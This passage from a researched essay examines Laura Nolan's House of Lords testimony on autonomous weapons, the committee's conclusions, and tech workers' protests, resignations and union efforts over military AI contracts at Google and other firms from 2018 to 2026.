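A commander might avoid this problem by setting a value for each type of target in advance, or by updating the weapon over a data link. Nolan had partly answered this in 2020, when she told The Irish Times that the reason for wanting autonomy was to operate beyond the range of human communications and hunt things that move. A value set in advance could be out of date by the time such a weapon found its target. But her argument depends on what information the weapon has, so it does not rule out a machine that could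 judge proportionality. Enemark went further and said that only humans can make that judgment, which makes delegating it to a machine "philosophical nonsense, arguably".

### Lord Houghton's objection

Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the British armed forces, thought people might be able to safely delegate more decisions to machines as technology improved. He proposed to "proceed with caution", provided that the armed forces never fielded a weapon whose behaviour people could not understand or forecast, and that every weapon remained under meaningful human control. Machines might then gradually take on proportionality judgments, while the commander who authorised them remained legally responsible. He pointed out that some ships already have defences that fire automatically, because incoming weapons arrive too fast for people to react.

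Nolan replied that autonomy always adds risk, so armed forces should use it only where it brings a real advantage, there is no alternative and the risks are manageable. "You do not want to sprinkle autonomy fairy dust on everything military," she said. A commander facing a column of tanks, for example, would rather choose the moment to attack, perhaps when the tanks were in a ravine. She also warned against drawing too many lessons from defensive systems, whose operators are on site and "can look out the window". A weapon that roams and chooses its own targets is far more complex.

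Houghton said he understood the difference and was claiming only that advances might gradually make more delegation safe. That claim is hard to dispute, since Nolan gave good reasons to go slowly but none that shows the limit can never move. However, Houghton's first condition is stricter than it sounds. If Nolan is right that possible outcomes multiply quickly when many parts of a system interact, commanders could not forecast what many roaming weapons would do, and Houghton would have to keep those out of service too.

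### What she would ban

Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked whether the Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons. Nolan said no, it was "certainly not asking anybody to get rid of their missile defence". The campaign wanted a binding treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. For her, the main question was whether they should be able to target people at all, which she thought "very dangerous and problematic". Hamilton said he had taken the campaign's name literally.

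He had some excuse, because Nolan had sounded more sweeping in 2019. In an article that year, she called for a treaty banning the development and use of autonomous weapons. She told Benson, in an interview for *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, that they should become taboo "in the same way that chemical and biological weapons are". Benson reported that she wanted every country to promise not to develop them.

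Nolan's position changed less between 2019 and 2023 than it appears to have. Computing quotes her as saying in September 2019 that she did not want to ban anti-missile defences, since they were "under full human control". She left them out in 2019 because she did not count them as autonomous weapons, while in 2023 she treated them as autonomous weapons that a treaty could allow. Her approach to other autonomous weapons did change. A weapon that attacks radars or empty vehicles would have fallen under the ban she wanted in 2019, but it might be legal with restrictions under her 2023 position.

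Neither version would have covered Maven as Google described it, with analysts reviewing what the software flagged. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore leave engineers to decide for themselves whether to do the kind of work that led Nolan to resign.

### Industry and "mutiny"

Lord Mitchell asked about the role of private companies and whether AI developers were unwilling to work in defence. Nolan advised the committee to take industry's opinions "with a pinch of salt", since many companies were trying to sell something. But she said many weapons manufacturers would welcome clearer regulation because they did not know what they could responsibly build. Yusef gave the example of the arms company Saab, whose chief executive had said it was setting its own limits because states had failed to.

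Nolan said clear limits would also reassure staff that nobody would turn their work "towards ends with which they are not comfortable". This seems right for engineers who accept defence work but worry about where it might lead. Such limits would do little to reassure those who object to what the rules permit.

Mitchell asked Nolan, "Is there much mutiny by staff?" She said she had left Google because it insisted on pursuing Maven, "so, yes, there are certainly some of us". Her answer simplifies her story, because Google had said before she left that it would not renew the contract. It also doesn't show how many engineers share her view. But the committee later found that ethical concerns made it harder to recruit AI specialists for the Ministry of Defence, as did salaries about half those in the private sector.

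### The committee's conclusions

The House of Lords committee published its report on 1 December 2023 and called it *Proceed with Caution*, a phrase of Houghton's. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) reproduces all 36 of the report's conclusions and recommendations. Several are close to Nolan's views. The committee thought that testing autonomous weapons against every possible scenario "may be impossible" and that real-world training data was limited. It said the government must build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys. It also called for a swift international agreement prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), left open whether the agreement should be a binding treaty.

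The committee did not recommend a ban on targeting people. It thought that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties, and asked the government to compare their performance with that of fallible, human-operated weapons. Human error had also come up at the hearing. After Yusef described software that had labelled a cat as a dog, Lord Sarfraz said he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat himself, and Yusef replied, "I assume you did not shoot it." Nolan had ended her 2019 article by saying that nobody could build a robot "free of errors". The committee's comparison is a fairer test, because nobody can train an error-free soldier either.

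In February 2024 the government accepted the need for meaningful human control but said existing humanitarian law was enough. It refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons because it feared others would use one as a starting point for a ban. Houghton was still irritated with the witnesses that April. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024), he called some of them "technical doom-mongers", without naming anyone, and urged the government not to let undue caution hold up progress. He also declared that he advised three companies with an interest in military AI. Yet he thought the need to preserve human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

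### Which of her claims still hold

Progress in driverless cars has badly weakened Nolan's comparison between them and autonomous weapons. In early 2020 she told The Irish Times that companies had worked on driverless cars for a decade or more and might never make them good enough for the roads, even though driving is a much simpler problem than choosing targets. Waymo now carries passengers in driverless cars on public roads and, according to its published data, they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in comparable driving. So engineers can make an autonomous system safer than people at a well-defined task. War remains harder, because Waymo could practise on real roads for years and other drivers were not trying to fool its cars.

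Two of her other claims now look too strong. In 2019 she wrote that modern AI could not give any reasoning people could understand. Language models now generate plain-English explanations of their answers, although these may not reflect how the models produced the answers. In 2023 she said people had to script what even the most advanced systems should do in each context. By October 2025 engineers were using AI agents with much more freedom. According to USENIX's *SREcon25 Europe/Middle East/Africa Program* (2025), Peter Jausovec of the software company Solo.io presented agents that write infrastructure configurations, manage changes through to deployment and check the results.

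Nolan's warnings about deception have held up better. At the same conference, Derek Chamorro, head of security at Together AI, spoke about defending AI systems against malicious inputs and poisoned training data, and called continuous adversarial testing essential. He was talking about commercial services, but an army would face enemies at least as determined. Programs also still have too many possible states to test them all.

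More capable AI would not settle who is responsible for an unlawful strike. The law professor Yuval Shany was still discussing this "accountability gap" in Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* in April 2026.

### What engineers may delegate

Nolan raised the question of delegation with her own profession on 8 October 2025, at the same conference in Dublin. She and Niall Murphy, who runs Stanza Systems, the start-up where she works, invited site reliability engineers to a 95-minute discussion of their moral responsibilities when they use AI (Nolan and Murphy, 2025, *Responsible Use of ML in SRE Work*).

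They advertised questions, without answers, about what engineers can reasonably delegate to AI tools, what they need to keep doing themselves and why, and how they should manage tools that may "hallucinate" or behave unpredictably. They also asked where AI could reduce the burden on the people who run software without creating unacceptable risks, so they evidently thought some delegation was worthwhile. The stakes are usually lower than in war, and an engineer who accepts bad code from a chatbot, as Nolan did, can often fix it afterwards.

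## Tech workers' refusals and their results, 2018–2026

Several other technology workers protested publicly against military AI at about the same time as Laura Nolan. Liz O'Sullivan worked at Clarifai, which had its own Maven contract. She asked its chief executive to rule out work on autonomous weapons and resigned in January 2019 after he declined. Amr Gaber, a Google engineer who had opposed Maven, was one of seven organisers of a walkout in November 2018 by about 20,000 employees over Google's handling of sexual harassment. Google then stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

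By 2024 Google had become much less tolerant of employee protest. Abdalla recounts that employees held sit-ins at its offices that April to protest against Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, co-wrote the announcement. Google replaced its list of banned uses with a test of whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Hassabis has since told staff that the principles have not changed. That claim is hard to accept, because Google can now decide case by case on uses that the old list ruled out.

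### "Any lawful purpose"

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept terms allowing it to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's existing military contract set limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in late February the company refused to drop them. Beatrice Nolan of Fortune reports that the Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic sued, and Rita Lin, a federal judge hearing the case, called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

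OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI signed one too. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so its decision angered staff and customers. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

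Google signed its contract with the Pentagon in late April. The contract says that mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight are not intended uses of Google's AI, and that the technology "should not" serve either purpose. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract appeared to omit that requirement and to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of the text.

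Restricting AI to "lawful" uses can still allow mass surveillance of Americans, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it.

These contracts also make it harder for engineers to refuse. In 2017 Google needed Laura Nolan's team to do a particular job, and she could decline it. The 2026 contract covers Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so anyone who improves Gemini may be improving a military tool. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to the reporter Beatrice Nolan worried that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help harm people. Laura Nolan told the same reporter that these staff had not necessarily expected to work for a defence contractor, "as suddenly they are".

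### The letter and the resignations

When news of the likely deal leaked, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work. By early May it had about 1,000 signatures. The 2018 letter against Maven gathered about 4,000, when Google was roughly half the size. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. It never announced the contract internally, and many employees did not know about it, according to the anonymous researcher.

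At least three people left over the deal, and their reasons differ.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, first campaigned against Google's cloud sales to US immigration agencies, after federal agents shot two people dead in January 2026. He then spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, and wrote a 25-page proposal for binding contract limits and an internal review body. He sent it to Hassabis, who referred him to policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment of it. He left because the contract Google signed had no enforceable limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He did not object to all military work, and his proposal would have allowed missile defence.

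René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android's security, resigned in June. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reports that he blamed the new military contracts and called his decision "unavoidable".

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who worked on the electricity grid, had the broadest objection. She opposed both Nimbus and the Pentagon contract. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". In her resignation letter, she went further and argued that the race to deploy AI agents in today's society will be "a net evil". She stopped working in April, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

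Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also left in August. He had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 he signed a court brief backing Anthropic. But there is no public evidence that he left because of the Pentagon deal, so it would be wrong to count him with the other three.

### The union drive

DeepMind's staff in London have tried to gain a formal say over military work. In May 2026 they launched a bid for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The Communication Workers Union announced in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Only people who had already joined the union are counted in that figure, so it is weak evidence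 of what the rest of the lab thinks. The union said that its members wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. The two sides have 20 working days to negotiate, or longer if both agree to extend the talks. If the talks fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

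On 1 December, DeepMind staff had not yet held the deciding vote on a union, but it was near. The union would represent 1,200 people, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Its organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that could help governments carry out surveillance or kill civilians indiscriminately. DeepMind's lawyers reply that a union could negotiate only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays.

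British law partly supports the company's position. A union recognised through the statutory procedure has a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else. The organisers could therefore win the vote and still not get the right to refuse. Even if they won that right, people who train Gemini might find it hard to exercise, since the military version is not a separate project they could decline.

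Other unions are also recruiting at Google. Prospect, which represents professionals, won access to the company's UK offices in November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Google has more than 7,000 UK staff (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect's stated aims are a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, and do not include military contracts.

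### The lifetime ban on criticism

One quick result of Liguori's resignation was her disclosure of a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bars staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. She had expected that Google might fire her for her activism, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

Other DeepMind staff also challenged the clause, warning that it could silence concerns about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google said it would ease the terms for new recruits. In the first week of November, about a fortnight after Liguori resigned, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. By December, Google was also considering amending existing contracts, Steinhorn reports.

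An amendment would be worth much more than the executive's assurance. A company can decide later to enforce the clause, and former employees who remember signing it may stay silent to be safe.

### Nolan's explanation for the loss of influence

In May 2026 Laura Nolan told Fortune that tech workers had less influence than in 2018. She said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position, and companies wanted to move money into AI, which they thought might replace engineers. Staff had "never been particularly well organized", because the industry had usually treated them well. Google had also learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so "it is harder to organize internally now".

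Good evidence supports what she says about organisation. Steinhorn cites US government figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10 per cent in other industries.

In July 2026, union leaders gave Pichai a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google employees, ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports. More than four times as many people signed it as signed the military letter. Google's employees can evidently still organise in large numbers, and many of them are worried about their jobs, as Nolan says. The comparison is rough, because a union ran the layoff petition and many staff had not heard of the Pentagon deal. Some may also mind military work less than their predecessors did.

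Liguori's experience fits what Nolan says about internal communication. Liguori told Breese that when she posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels, Google deleted any that contained the word "genocide", citing a ban on "aggressive language". Turner had an easier time organising, even though Google has made it harder. He criticised the Pentagon's terms in a DeepMind discussion channel and wrote privately to colleagues who reacted with a heart. He says about 250 people signed his petition to Dean within a day or two.

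Nolan's point about replacement applies better to ordinary software engineers than to DeepMind's researchers. The union's supporters say that these researchers are scarce, that the company worries about losing them, and that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Liguori thinks Google could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini. She may be right, but nobody has tried it. Steinhorn's newsletter also belongs to the Worker Agency, a communications firm that campaigns for workers, so it is likely to favour the organisers' view. Turner, by contrast, judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, and concentrated on persuading Dean, whom it could hardly replace.

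### What research on worker protest adds

Abdalla searched an archive of American newspapers for protests and other political actions by workers at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025. Of nearly 12,000 articles, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. About 14 per cent concerned war or Palestine, and twice as many concerned pay, benefits and other working conditions.

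The big technology layoffs that Nolan cites began in 2022, so they cannot account for a decline that started around 2020. Closing the mailing lists could have contributed earlier. Newspapers may also have lost interest in the subject, as Abdalla acknowledges, in which case the real decline was smaller.

Abdalla emphasises two changes that Nolan did not mention to Fortune: companies retaliate more against protesters, and they sign contracts that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from workers. Google dismissed the people who sat in over Nimbus, and the Nimbus contract forbids it to withdraw the service, even if employees convince every executive. In 2018, by contrast, Google could let Maven lapse because that contract was short and management was free not to renew it.

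Pressure from government may matter even more. In 2018 the Pentagon did not threaten to punish Google for leaving Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon had just tried to cut off Anthropic, and several of Google's competitors had already accepted the terms Google's staff wanted it to reject. Even a well-organised workforce would have had to persuade management to take a much bigger risk than leaving Maven had been.

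### Stopping a project

Workers' protests ended Google's part in Maven, and Diane Greene's remark that the backlash had hurt the company is unusually direct evidence that they caused Google's decision to leave. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company with close ties to the military, became the most important of them, and its Maven Smart System now combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence for officers choosing targets. US Central Command said in 2024 that it had used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. NATO bought a version in 2025.

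So the programme became roughly what Nolan had feared, without Google as a contractor. This doesn't undermine her own argument, which rests on not taking part, but it should discourage anyone who refuses in order to prevent the harm.

Employees did better against the Dragonfly search engine. Google cancelled it, and Abdalla counts the cancellation among their successes. They probably did better because Dragonfly was Google's own product, so no customer was waiting to hire another company to finish it. Military customers usually have another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

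### Delaying a project

There is little sign that the protest delayed Maven itself, since Google kept working on it until another company took over.

The protests seem to have delayed Google's wider return to military work by several years. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Employees had pressed for a policy like the AI principles, and the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap had delayed work towards the certifications. It is impossible to say how much each of these mattered, and Google might have lost to Amazon or Microsoft even if it had stayed in the competition. In December 2022 it won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI.

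The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests, and that employees' signatures on the brief supporting Anthropic had added to their doubts. Google signed a contract the following month, so any delay this caused in the negotiations was short.

### Changing company rules

The 2018 principles lasted less than seven years. Judging by JEDI, they had some effect, but Google's management could remove them as easily as it had adopted them, and did so when military work became more attractive. Employees had no contractual right to them. If the DeepMind union won a right to refuse certain work in a collective agreement, Google could not remove that right on its own.

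Google still has some internal checks on military work. In 2026 it reportedly withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review, though it is unclear whether employee pressure played any part. Such a review works only if the company knows what the customer intends to do, and Google often won't know that when Gemini runs on classified networks.

OpenAI's promise to renegotiate suggests that pressure can still improve the terms of a contract. But OpenAI faced a customer boycott as well as staff dissent, and Google's deal attracted much less public attention.

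### Informing the public

Refusals have been most reliable at making information public. Employees made Maven a public issue in 2018, and Liguori did the same for DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism. The ban was also easier to challenge than a weapons contract, because Google could drop it without losing a customer or helping a competitor.

Abdalla also asked current and recent employees of Google and Microsoft who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. They ranked quitting in the lower half for impact, but thought quitting in protest achieved much more than quitting quietly and was only slightly riskier. Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and they gave opinions, so this is weak evidence about what works. Their view of quitting in protest does fit the cases of Nolan and Liguori, who both had more effect through what they said after resigning than through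 the loss of their labour.
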